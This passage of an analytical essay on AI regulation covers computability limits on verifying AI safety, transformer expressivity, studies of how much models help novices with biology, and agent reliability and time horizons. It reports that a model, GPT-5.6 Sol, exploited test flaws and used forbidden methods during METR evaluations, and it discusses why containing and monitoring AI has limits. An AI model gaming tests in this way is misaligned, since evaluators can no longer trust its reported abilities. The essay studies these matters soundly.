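Such a checker would have to settle unsolved mathematical problems. Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have been trying to prove since 1742, holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A programmer could write a short program that tests 4, 6, 8 and so on, and erases the hospital records on a server if it finds an exception. This program is harmful only if the conjecture is false, so the checker would have to determine whether the conjecture is true.

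Running the program in isolation and watching it wouldn't solve the problem either, because a program that has not stopped yet may still stop later. Even a tiny machine can run for a very long time before it stops. Alfonseca and colleagues mention a Turing machine with five working states that stops after 47,176,870 steps and one with six that runs for more than 10^36534 steps.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem that extends this result to almost every question about what programs do. If a property depends only on a program's behaviour, and some programs have it while others don't, then no procedure can decide for every program whether it has that property. One such property is accepting exactly one input, as a password checker should. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies the theorem to AI systems and concludes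 that no procedure can verify in general that they behave safely. It also notes that the theorem does not cover questions about a program's description, such as whether it has at most 100 states, which can be answered by inspecting the description.

Harm is easier to identify in the proof than in practice, because the harmful action is a known command and the only uncertainty is whether the program will run it. Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing email poses a different problem. A filter fails there because it lacks the relevant facts, which unlimited computing power wouldn't supply.

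### Whether a language model is a universal machine

These results apply to models only if models are general computers in Turing's sense, and whether they are depends on what surrounds them.

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, it updates its representations of all the tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, combining information from other tokens. After the last layer, it produces one new token. Each pass therefore ends after an amount of computation that can be predicted from the length of the input.

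*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves a limit on what a transformer can compute in a single pass. It assumes that the precision of the numbers inside the model grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Under that assumption, a pass can do no more than a class of circuits called TC0, which consist of simple gates that check whether enough of their inputs are switched on. A longer input may need more gates, but the longest chain of gates from input to output stays the same length. If some widely held conjectures are true, a single pass therefore can't reliably solve large systems of linear equations or large planning problems. The paper concludes that transformers are "not Turing-complete in practice", meaning that they are not universal.

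The result is about exact answers to problems of unlimited size, so a model may still do well on small ones. No one has proved the conjectures either. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) notes that TC0 might contain every problem that computers can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. But a single pass always stops, so it isn't a universal machine, whether or not the conjectures are true.

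But chatbots rarely answer in a single pass. The model's software adds each new token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Many models also produce pages of intermediate working, called a chain of thought, before the answer. This working serves as a memory because the model can refer back to it. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) found that what a transformer can compute depends on how fast the working grows as the input gets longer. The table combines their results with later ones from Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey.

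| Length of the chain of thought | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only what TC0 circuits can |
| Grows with the logarithm of the input's length | Little or nothing more |
| Grows in proportion to the input's length | Anything that a machine with a fixed number of states can, and some harder problems |
| Grows as a power of the input's length | Exactly the problems that computers can solve in polynomial time |
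| Unlimited | Anything that a Turing machine can |

The table describes what a transformer could do with suitable weights, but training may not produce those weights. Some of the results also assume slightly idealised versions of the design. Still, *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) shows that a large language model can simulate a universal Turing machine without outside help, as long as nothing limits the length of its chain of thought.

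In an earlier experiment, *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) instead connected Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B to an external memory, leaving the model's weights unchanged. Schuurmans points out that a model that can read only a limited amount of text, such as 4,096 tokens, is by itself no more powerful than a machine with a fixed number of states. The external memory had labelled entries for each square of a Turing machine's tape, the position of the head and the next instruction. In each cycle, a simple program fetched the instruction, inserted the symbol under the head and sent the resulting prompt to the model. It then found the memory changes in the model's reply, made them and started again.

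Schuurmans wrote one instruction for each of the 15 states of Neary and Woods's universal machine. For instance, if the machine was in its first state and the head was over a 0, the model had to reply that the 0 should stay, the head should move right and the machine should enter its second state. The model could only ever receive 29 different prompts. Schuurmans tried them all, with randomness in the model's replies switched off, and every reply was correct. Since each cycle starts with one of those prompts, the system will simulate the universal machine correctly for any number of cycles, as long as its memory doesn't fill up.

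He had to work hard for this result. Some other models failed, and he couldn't get reliable answers to instructions like "if this, do that, otherwise do something else". He expected these difficulties to be easier to overcome with better models. The proof needs only 29 correct replies, so it doesn't show how the model behaves with any other prompt.

The experiment supports Howard's description of models as general-purpose computing devices, provided the model has a memory, which an agent scaffold supplies. But a cheap laptop could simulate the same Turing machine far faster than Schuurmans's system, and anyone who wants to run a forbidden program already has a laptop. So if models deserve special rules, the reason can't be their universality.

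Howard also writes that people can use a full model "for anything". These proofs support that claim only in the sense that a model with enough memory can carry out any program someone gives it. They don't show that the model has the knowledge to do everything. A system could be universal and contain no information about chemistry, like a new laptop. Even if nobody can restrict which programs such a system could run, a developer might still be able to restrict what knowledge the model contains, and the proofs have no bearing on whether that would work.

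### What a regulator can still require

The title *Superintelligence cannot be contained* sounds as if it settled the policy question. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which itself doubts that anyone can keep powerful AI confined, is more careful and accepts the proof "only for arbitrary programs". The proof shows that every checker fails on some program. It doesn't show that the checker fails on the programs people actually want to run. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) makes the same point about the halting problem. Every procedure goes wrong in infinitely many cases, but it may still be right in others. (Infinitely many can also be a small share: there are infinitely many multiples of a trillion.)

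A useful checker may also answer "don't know". An official who approves only programs that have passed a strict check will reject many harmless programs but need not approve a harmful one. Engineers use this approach where mistakes can kill, writing programs in a restricted form that makes a proof of correctness possible. Alfonseca and colleagues mention train scheduling as an example. A time limit is another way round the theorem. Nobody can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, but anyone can switch it off after an hour.

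*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies both ideas to AI. A network with a fixed number of layers always stops, and its input has a maximum size, so in principle someone could test every possible input. In practice there are far too many to test, since an input of only 1,000 bits, roughly the size of a short sentence, has about 10^301 possible values. If a programmer puts the network in a loop, as an agent scaffold does, the system may run forever, and testing every input is no longer guaranteed to work even in principle. Limiting the number of steps restores that guarantee.

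They also describe an arrangement that avoids prediction. The model produces an answer, a second program checks it, and the system substitutes a harmless reply if the check fails. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the second program checks only that one answer and doesn't have to predict what the model would do with other inputs. Providers of hosted models do something similar when they filter answers. However, the result depends on how good the check is, and an agent may cause harm through a series of steps that are each acceptable. Researchers have proved similar limits for attempts to contain or monitor an AI system from outside, as a filter does. Only testing can show how well real filters work.

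A more basic objection is that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real machines. Turing's machine has an endless tape, but every real computer has finite memory and so can be in only a finite number of states. If it returns to an earlier state with no new input, it will repeat itself forever. An inspector could in principle run any program until it either stopped or repeated a state. The same is true of a model with a limited context window (the amount of text it can take into account), which Kolaitis and Sengupta say might be 256,000 tokens.

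Melo and colleagues accept the objection that real machines have finite memory, but think it makes little practical difference. A memory of one million bits, far smaller than a phone's, has 2^1,000,000 possible states, too many for any inspector to work through. They add that checking one computer would require a much bigger one, which would need a still bigger one to check it, and so on. They are right that perfect checking remains infeasible. But finite memory does make it logically possible, even though it would take an astronomical amount of computation, and anyone who argues from this difficulty has to consider checks that need less computation and are good enough.

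The proof also assumes a form of control that policy can use, which is isolating a computer from the world. In the second step, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that T harms nobody while it runs because it is isolated in this way. This is justified because an abstract Turing machine has no means of acting on the world. But real computers also need some connection to the world before they can do damage. A computer that can run every program still can't make a virus without access to a laboratory, or send a blackmail threat without a network. Howard's own proposal to secure laboratories and DNA printers relies on this.

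Alfonseca and colleagues have an answer to much of this, at least for the very powerful systems they have in mind. Complete isolation would remove the benefits of such a system along with the danger. Restricted programs wouldn't be enough either, they argue, because people will want help with epidemics, poverty and climate change, and those problems need an unrestricted program that can take in the state of the whole world. This argument is serious and gets stronger as people ask AI systems to do more, but it is a prediction about which systems will be useful, and the theorem doesn't prove it. Alfonseca and colleagues also concede that people run billions of programs every day without proof of safety and are confident "for all practical purposes" that their phones won't start a nuclear war. They doubt that this confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, and say computability theory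 can't settle that question.

### Who owns the machine

Most of these replies don't refute Doctorow's argument, because it doesn't depend on perfect checking. A console maker can keep a list of approved programs and block all the others, without solving the undecidable problem of whether an unknown program is harmful. Doctorow objects that somebody else then controls the owner's machine. He mentions personal computers designed to start only approved operating systems, and human rights activists' fear that repressive governments would approve only systems with surveillance built in.

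Doctorow's warning applies much less to a hosted model than to a laptop with hidden software, because the provider owns the machine and its customers have bought a service. The provider can therefore refuse a request without secretly taking over anyone's property. It can still read what its customers write, which is a real loss of privacy, but it can tell them so, and they can go elsewhere.

The argument applies in full to an open-weight model on someone's own computer. To prevent misuse there, and not just punish it afterwards, a government would need to control what the computer runs. Howard quotes Yo Shavit, an AI policy researcher who has studied ways to build monitoring into AI chips. Shavit acknowledged that exhaustive enforcement in hardware would mean "surveilling and policing individual citizens' use of their personal computers", and considered that ethically unacceptable. Whether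 a government could avoid such surveillance by controlling only large data centres, or by keeping weights from spreading, depends on facts about chips and security that can't be derived from a theorem.

Singularity Weblog's *Copyright Was Just The Beginning* summarises Doctorow's talk and describes the task as reducing the harm of general-purpose computing "without recourse to spyware". This position is more demanding than Howard's comparison with a pen suggests, because it requires accepting that the harm is real and finding defences that leave people in charge of their own machines.

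Howard is right that it would be unreasonable for a law to require developers to prove that a model with memory and tools could never do harm, whatever anyone asked of it, although his argument is inexact for real systems because their memory is finite. But safety laws rarely require such proof, so the drawbacks of weaker measures matter more. For models on private computers, those drawbacks may include the kind of surveillance Doctorow described.

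## The reply that a model built from human knowledge differs in kind from other tools

People who make this reply to Howard can accept that language models and laptops are both general-purpose computers, but they argue that only the model comes with expertise. Someone who wants to use a new laptop or a pen to help make a poison must first learn how from another source, because neither tool contains any knowledge of chemistry. A language model already contains such knowledge from training on textbooks and laboratory manuals.

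But libraries also contain expertise, and nobody restricts them for that reason, so the reply has to depend on what a model does with its knowledge and not just on how much it has. A library reader must know which book to look for, work out how a general method applies to the equipment available, and notice when something has gone wrong. A model can take a vague description of a problem, choose a method, adapt it and suggest why the last attempt failed. Until recently, a beginner needed a teacher or an experienced colleague for that kind of help, and those people can question the request, refuse it or call the police.

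### Skill as a barrier to misuse

The argument matters most for biological weapons. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* claims that misuse has been unlikely because so few people could get access to dangerous pathogens and learn to handle them. It cites the Virology Capabilities Test, which researchers wrote with 57 expert virologists and which has 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory problems. Several leading models scored higher than most of the human experts. If a lack of skill has limited this work to specialists, and models now have that skill, amateurs may soon be able to do it too.

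It is hard to know how far lack of skill explains why biological attacks are rare. They may be rare mainly because hardly anyone wants to carry one out, which is close to Howard's point that most people are not hostile. But the spread of skill matters more when few people are hostile. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people in a country would like to start an epidemic and one adult in 10,000 has the necessary training. If the wish and the training are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.01. If models brought the same ability within reach of one adult in 100, and the number of hostile people stayed the same, the expected number would rise to 1.

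This calculation leaves a lot out. The wish and the training are probably related, since someone determined enough can study biology, and an attacker also needs materials and luck. The calculation also assumes that a model turns an untrained person into a capable one, which is the part that researchers can test.

### What developers don't know about their own models

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), the white paper that prompted Howard's essay, starts from the breadth of the training data, which gives a model abilities that nobody specifically planned. It doesn't describe models as stores of human knowledge. It defines frontier models as highly capable general models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose a severe risk to public safety. Its first example of such an ability is letting a non-expert design and make a biological or chemical weapon.

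They argue that a developer, unlike a pen maker, doesn't have a full list of what its product can do and can't easily get one. A model's average error on its training task falls smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but particular abilities, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, sometimes appear quite suddenly. The paper acknowledges that some researchers dispute this. Nobody can test every task that a general model might be good at. Users have also found new abilities after release, such as when they discovered that a model solves more problems if told to reason step by step.

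This is a serious objection to regulating only uses. Such rules work best when officials can say in advance where the danger lies, which is why the rules concentrate on places like hospitals and power stations. If a model is good at something dangerous that its developer never tested for, anyone could be the first to notice. Anderljung and colleagues therefore want developers to assess a model's dangers before release, let outside experts examine it, and repeat the assessment when users find new ways to make it more capable.

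Ignorance about a product isn't unique to AI. A drug company doesn't know all the side effects of a new medicine, so regulators require trials before it goes on sale. The comparison helps Anderljung and colleagues, because it shows that a government can require testing without claiming that the product is harmful. But regulators had already seen medicines injure people, whereas Anderljung and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the models then in use did not yet seem to have abilities as dangerous as the ones they had in mind. They based their case for testing on what the next generation of models might be able to do.

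Dangerous abilities don't require a general model either. Anderljung and colleagues mention an experiment in which researchers had a narrow drug-discovery system search for the most toxic molecules it could find. It produced over 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted would be at least as deadly. The white paper leaves such systems to other laws, partly because a developer who deliberately builds a dangerous narrow model has shown its intent and is easier to hold liable. The developer of a general model can honestly say that it was trying to build something useful. Dangerous knowledge is dangerous in either kind of model, but in a general one it is harder to spot, and it is harder to hold anyone responsible for it.

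### The comparison with dual-use biology

Grinbaum and Adomaitis think governments should treat research on powerful language models as biologists treat their riskiest experiments. They point out that the Fink Report's definition of dual-use research is not limited to the life sciences. In 2007 a US advisory board on biosecurity turned that definition into seven categories of worrying research, such as work that makes a germ more harmful, easier to spread or harder to detect. Grinbaum and Adomaitis rewrote these categories for AI.

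Some of the translations from biology to language models are loose. For example, one category covers research that defeats a vaccine. The paper's counterpart is that language models have developed faster than the tools used against them, such as fact-checking software and watermarks that mark a text as machine-made. That may be true, but it is also true of junk email and photo editing, and it lacks the precision of the original category. The paper concedes that a digital system isn't harmful in itself in the way a toxin is.

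Grinbaum and Adomaitis have a better answer to the objection that germs exist in nature while people make models. The altered H5N1 bird flu virus did not exist in nature either. Scientists made it to study it, and critics still thought that making it had increased the risk of a pandemic. Grinbaum and Adomaitis also compare cheap fine-tuning to standardised genetic parts, which made it much easier for amateurs to build biological systems. Cheap fine-tuning has done something similar for language models.

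The most useful part of the precedent is that biologists came to accept that information, such as the 1918 influenza paper, can be a hazard. In that respect a model resembles the paper more than the virus. But an editor can read a paper before publishing it and ask the scientists to remove something, while nobody can read a model that way, and a model covers thousands of subjects. The precedent therefore gives good support for the worry about models but much less for any particular remedy. Grinbaum and Adomaitis add that the biological rules mostly work by attaching conditions to government research money, which the companies that build large models don't depend on.

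### Libraries, markets and bureaucracies

Not everyone who sees a model as a collection of human knowledge concludes that it needs special rules. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, a 2025 article in *Science*, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue that a model is a new way for people to use what other people have learned, not an intelligent agent. They class it with libraries, markets and bureaucracies. A market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know about a product into one number, and a bureaucracy condenses the lives of millions of citizens into forms and categories. A language model condenses text in a similar way, and like the others it loses a good deal of information in the process.

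Farrell and his co-authors start from much the same premise as the reply to Howard but classify models differently. If a model belongs with libraries, it is new in the way that printing was new. Printing was a very large change, but nobody needed to invent a separate category of dangerous object for the printing press.

The classification doesn't settle how to regulate models, however. Governments mostly leave libraries alone, but they regulate markets heavily, and whole branches of law restrain bureaucracies. Someone who agreed entirely with the *Science* article could still favour strict rules for models, or none. A regulator would need to know how much easier a model makes it to do harm, and can't learn that from the description of a model as a store of human knowledge.

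Governments sometimes restrict objects because of the knowledge in them. *What the Anthropic fight says about AI regulation*, a post about US export controls on Farrell's newsletter Programmable Mutter, draws on the historians Mario Daniels and John Krige. They argue that the main purpose of these controls has been to restrict knowledge and know-how, which a foreign buyer can extract from a machine by taking it apart. On their account, officials ask whether an export would help a foreign country "close a gap it cannot fill with its own knowledge". Farrell worries that such questions require difficult judgments and leave officials a great deal of discretion.

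Uplift studies address much the same question about individuals by measuring whether a model helps someone with little training do what they could not have done with the internet alone.

### Written problems

The clearest gains are in work that people can do on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of hard biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants, from fields such as English and philosophy, alternated between working with models and working with only the internet. Another 47, who could program, did longer coding and design tasks, usually one each, either with models or without them. The models were available in mid-2025 and included OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

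Access to models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, after adjustment for differences between people and questions. This is a large effect, a little more than a threefold increase. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also did better than human experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. The comparison is a bit unfair to the experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not use models or ask colleagues.

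Zhang and colleagues also tested part of the claim that models can act as teachers. They used software to analyse the participants' written answers and found that corrections of major errors appeared about 37 percentage points more often when people had models. The confidence interval runs from 6 to 67 points, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, but the result fits the idea that a model can correct a user's mistakes as well as look things up.

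The models gave no advantage on one long virology task. Participants scored 58% on average without them and 53% with them, a difference too small to show that either group did better. Zhang and colleagues think this is because everyone received the key scientific paper at the start, so nobody needed a model to find it. They also accidentally left out part of the task's instructions, and the models sometimes refused to help, so the result is weak evidence. If their explanation is right, though, much of a model's value to a novice lies in finding the right source, which a good librarian can also do.

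Novices using models often did worse than the models did alone. On a molecular biology test, novices with a model's help scored 25%, while a model alone scored 49%. The expertise was available, but the novices didn't know how to get it out of the model or didn't recognise it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has reported gains of a similar size in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of testing leading models. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* describes the report's biological findings. With a model, non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as they were with only the internet, and AISI checked in a laboratory whether the plans were feasible. It also found models significantly more helpful than PhD-level experts at working out why an experiment had failed.

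### Work at the bench

Carrying out a workable plan is harder than writing one, and the best evidence on whether novices can do it comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with hardly any laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters off, and 76 to use only the internet. The participants worked alone in a well-equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that together imitate the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

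Participants received training only in safety and, before they were randomly assigned to groups, in how to use language models. Hong and colleagues told participants what to produce but not how, and participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The trial's three core tasks were keeping human cells alive and growing, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group they came from.

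Four people in the group with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the group without them (6.6%). Results on the individual tasks tended to favour the group with models, but most were too uncertain to distinguish from chance. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, and the group with models succeeded about six days sooner.

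| What novices had to do | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about virology problems (Zhang and colleagues) | 5% | 28% |
| Answer questions about human pathogens (Zhang and colleagues) | 10% | 41% |
| Complete a virology task with the key paper supplied (Zhang and colleagues) | 58% | 53% |
| Keep cells growing in a laboratory (Hong and colleagues) | 55.3% | 68.8% |
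| Complete all three core laboratory tasks (Hong and colleagues) | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The last row supports only weak conclusions because few people in either group finished the core tasks. Hong and colleagues designed the trial expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish. With the lower numbers, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore combined the results from all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned beforehand, and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Models may therefore have made success slightly less likely or more than twice as likely, though they estimated the probability of some benefit at about 86%. People with models also got further before they stopped, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the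 researchers tracked.

The usual explanation for the difference between performance on screen and at the lab bench is tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and struggle to put into words. A written description of healthy cells, for example, is a poor substitute for seeing them. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Over the eight weeks, people who had models came to see them as less useful, while people who didn't became more convinced that models would have helped.

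But tacit knowledge doesn't explain everything in the trial. More than half the participants managed to grow cells with only the internet, and models helped most with this task. Hong and colleagues point out that this challenges the assumption that novices would struggle because people traditionally learn cell culture from a mentor. Models were least useful for assembling DNA, because they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. A better model could avoid these mistakes in its written answers without users becoming more skilful at lab work, so part of the barrier that held in 2025 may already be weaker.

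AISI's internal studies give a more worrying impression. Transformer quotes their conclusion that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks when given access to an LLM". Some of Hong and colleagues' novices also succeeded, including some who had no model, so this conclusion contradicts their study less directly than it seems to. To show uplift, a study has to compare novices who have a model with novices who don't. A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory made that comparison, and its results also leaned towards a benefit, but ten participants were too few to establish one.

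### How far the laboratory result applies

A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, says the result surprised most experts and led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat. He regards it as a snapshot of mid-2025. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. He would like such trials to be run about every six months. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared yet, so the best evidence on hands-on uplift comes from models that are now well over a year old.

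The trial could understate the danger for other reasons. Forty per cent of the participants with access to models never sent one a photograph of their work, although photographs might have helped the model identify mistakes. Real attackers might learn to use models better, or use software built for the purpose. Automated laboratories could also make some manual skills unnecessary. Anderljung and colleagues cite an early experiment in which researchers connected a language model to a laboratory it could operate remotely.

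The study could also overstate the danger. The participants had an equipped and stocked laboratory, unrestricted models and a four-hour session every weekday to practise. They did the tasks separately and didn't have to combine them into one project. An attacker would have to obtain everything without attracting attention and then get every step right in order. Hong and colleagues warn against using their numbers as an estimate of the worst case, and say that finishing the tasks wouldn't show that someone could set up a working laboratory.

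Perhaps the largest gap in the evidence concerns people who already have some training. They can recognise a bad answer, ask a better question and act on the reply, so a model may help them more than it helps a beginner. Anthropic's 2026 safety report on Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial with 33 participants in which biologists with PhD-level training planned a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with models scored 0.64 on average, and those with only the internet scored 0.37. Even the best plans were not fully workable. This was again a written exercise, and Anthropic was testing its own product, but it is plausible that the models helped.

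Models may also contribute ideas that haven't been published. OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, had GPT-5 try to improve a standard procedure for copying DNA over several rounds of real experiments, and OpenAI reports that the model introduced a new mechanism. A result like that doesn't fit the comparison of a model to a library, which holds only what people have already written. Medical researchers hope for the same kind of help.

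According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards partly because its own trials found that the model gave novices notable help with planning how to acquire a biological weapon. METR's author thinks companies should build such safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good ones take months to develop.

### A difference of kind or of degree

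A model differs in kind from a pen. A pen contains no information about viruses, so no amount of skill with a pen will get any out of it. Howard's comparison works as a point about guarantees, but it gives a poor idea of what a person gains by using a model.

For a would-be attacker in 2026, the realistic alternative to a model is a search engine, scientific papers and many instructional videos. Every trial described here used some version of that as its baseline. Compared with that baseline, the differences researchers have measured are differences of degree. They are large for written problems but modest and uncertain for novices doing laboratory work, at least with the models of 2025.

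The case for a difference in kind is stronger when a model is compared with the human expert it partly replaces. A virologist who helps a stranger grow a virus has to decide to do so, and will probably wonder why the stranger is asking. Search engines never had that discretion, but they couldn't do the virologist's job either. A model can do some of the job, and whether anything replaces the virologist's suspicion depends on the developer's safeguards. Zhang and colleagues found that about 90% of participants with models gave no sign of having trouble with the safeguards. Because the participants were answering test questions, not planning an attack, this is little evidence of how the safeguards would handle an explicit request for a weapon. It does suggest that a novice can learn a lot about dangerous biology without making such a request.

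Neither side should put too much weight on the choice between kind and degree. Laws often depend on differences of degree, as speed limits do, and a large enough increase in the number of people who can make a dangerous virus would justify restrictions even if each of them could in principle have learned the same things from a library. But a difference in kind wouldn't justify restrictions if it barely changed what people could do. METR's author gives a 15-percentage-point uplift as an example of a result that would be easier to interpret now that there is a baseline. If a later trial found that effect on the core tasks, about one novice in five would complete them, compared with one in fifteen using the internet alone.

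## The reply that a model in an agent scaffold is no longer a passive tool

Howard's premise that a model only calculates is true of a file of weights. But companies now sell models connected to systems that can act, and anyone with access to a model can connect it to such systems with an agent scaffold. Critics of the tool comparison reply that the combination isn't passive like a pen, because it keeps choosing and taking steps after its user has stopped giving instructions.

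### How an agent books a flight

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use flight booking as an example of an agent's task. Suppose a user wants the cheapest flight from London to Rome on Friday that arrives before six and allows a suitcase. A typical scaffold would go through these steps:

1. The scaffold writes a text containing the user's goal, a list of available tools (such as a flight search and a payment form) and the format for requesting each one.
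2. It runs the model on this text. The model returns a line that names the flight search and gives the two cities and the date.
3. Ordinary program code in the scaffold recognises the format and sends the search to a travel site.
4. The site returns a list of flights.
5. The scaffold adds the model's line and the list of flights to its stored text, which serves as the agent's memory.
6. It runs the model again on the longer text. This time the model might return a request for the cheapest airline's baggage rules, and the scaffold carries that out too.

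The loop continues until the model returns a line that marks the task as finished, or until the scaffold reaches a limit on steps or cost. In each round the model only turns text into more text, as Howard says. (The stored text is also the kind of memory that let Schuurmans's system simulate a universal computer.)

The user wrote the goal and a programmer wrote the loop that runs the agent, but neither wrote the sequence of steps. A dishwasher also works unattended, but its maker fixed the cycle in advance. If an agent looking for a flight finds that the cheapest airline charges £60 for a suitcase, it can compare other airlines, even though nobody planned for that. This flexibility makes agents useful, but it also means that nobody can list beforehand everything an agent will do.

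The scaffold still greatly affects how much damage a mistake can do. If it asks the user to confirm before it submits the payment form, a model that chooses the wrong flight wastes a few seconds. If it has a stored card number and no spending limit, the same mistake costs the user the fare. A programmer can switch between these arrangements without changing the model.

### Why small gains in a model matter so much

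Suppose a task has 32 steps, all of which must succeed, and each step succeeds or fails independently. An agent that is 95% reliable at each step will finish the task about 19% of the time (0.95^32 ≈ 0.19). An agent that is 99% reliable at each step will finish about 72% of the time, though the difference between the two might be hard to notice on single questions.

The same calculation gives the length of task an agent can manage. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of completing *H* steps in a row is *p* to the power *H*. Sinha and colleagues set this equal to a required success rate *s* and solve for *H*, which gives *H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*).

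| Reliability per step | Chance of finishing 32 steps | Steps the agent can finish half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | About 7 |
| 95% | 19% | About 14 |
| 99% | 72% | About 69 |
| 99.9% | 97% | About 693 |

This is a simplification because it assumes that one error ruins the task, whereas a real agent can often notice a failed step and try again. It also assumes that reliability stays constant, but Sinha and colleagues found that it often doesn't. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then supplied one word per turn and asked for a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But when one group of open-weight models had to answer without intermediate working, even the best of them had made at least one mistake by turn 15 in more than half of its runs.

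To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns. The more wrong answers they inserted, the more mistakes the model made later, as if it were continuing a pattern of errors. Larger models had the same weakness, but models trained to reason before answering did not. One of those, a version of GPT-5, could carry out more than 2,100 steps of the task in a single turn. So the table's exact figures aren't a forecast for any real agent, but a modest improvement in a model can still move an agent from nearly always failing at long tasks to often completing them.

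### Measuring agents by the length of their tasks

The best-known measure of this progress comes from METR. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on software tasks, had agents attempt the same tasks, and fitted a curve relating an agent's success rate to the time people needed. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon refers to the time people need, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete.

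In January, METR (2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and 320 minutes (about 5.3 hours) for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The leading models' horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and every 89 days since 2024. METR later corrected a mistake in its method. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes its values from METR's data file as of 6 October 2026, gives about 4.9 hours for Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February.

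The 12-hour figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 61 hours. METR's January set had 31 tasks that it expected to take people eight hours or more, but it had measured human times for only 5 of them and used estimates for the rest. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also points out that the tasks are tidier than most jobs. They have clear instructions, a program can score them, and they don't require the agent to deal with other people.

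Cheating has made the measurements even harder. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited flaws in the tests or used forbidden methods more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. The estimated horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust. The cheating is also evidence about agents, because it shows a model raising its score without solving the task as METR intended.

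The 80% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time, is much shorter than the 50% horizon. According to Metavert, it was about 49 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 70 minutes for Opus 4.6. Between those two models, the 50% horizon more than doubled but the 80% horizon grew by less than half, although the uncertainty in both is large.

This gap is also larger than the simple calculation about steps implies. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent might run a constant risk of failure for each minute of human work in a task. That would make its 80% horizon about a third of its 50% horizon, but for Opus 4.6 it is about a tenth. By 2026 Ord had concluded that an agent's risk of failure probably falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that METR's curves can't establish this, because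 a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same shape. The hard tasks stop agents early, so the agents still working are mostly on easy ones. METR's own results show such a mixture even among tasks of similar length. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

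How much reliability matters depends on who is using the agent. A bank or a hospital can't accept an agent that fails half the time, but a criminal often can. If an attack works three times in ten and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success. Failed attempts may alert the victim, so this advantage is greatest against people who aren't watching for attacks.

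### A simulated attack in 32 steps

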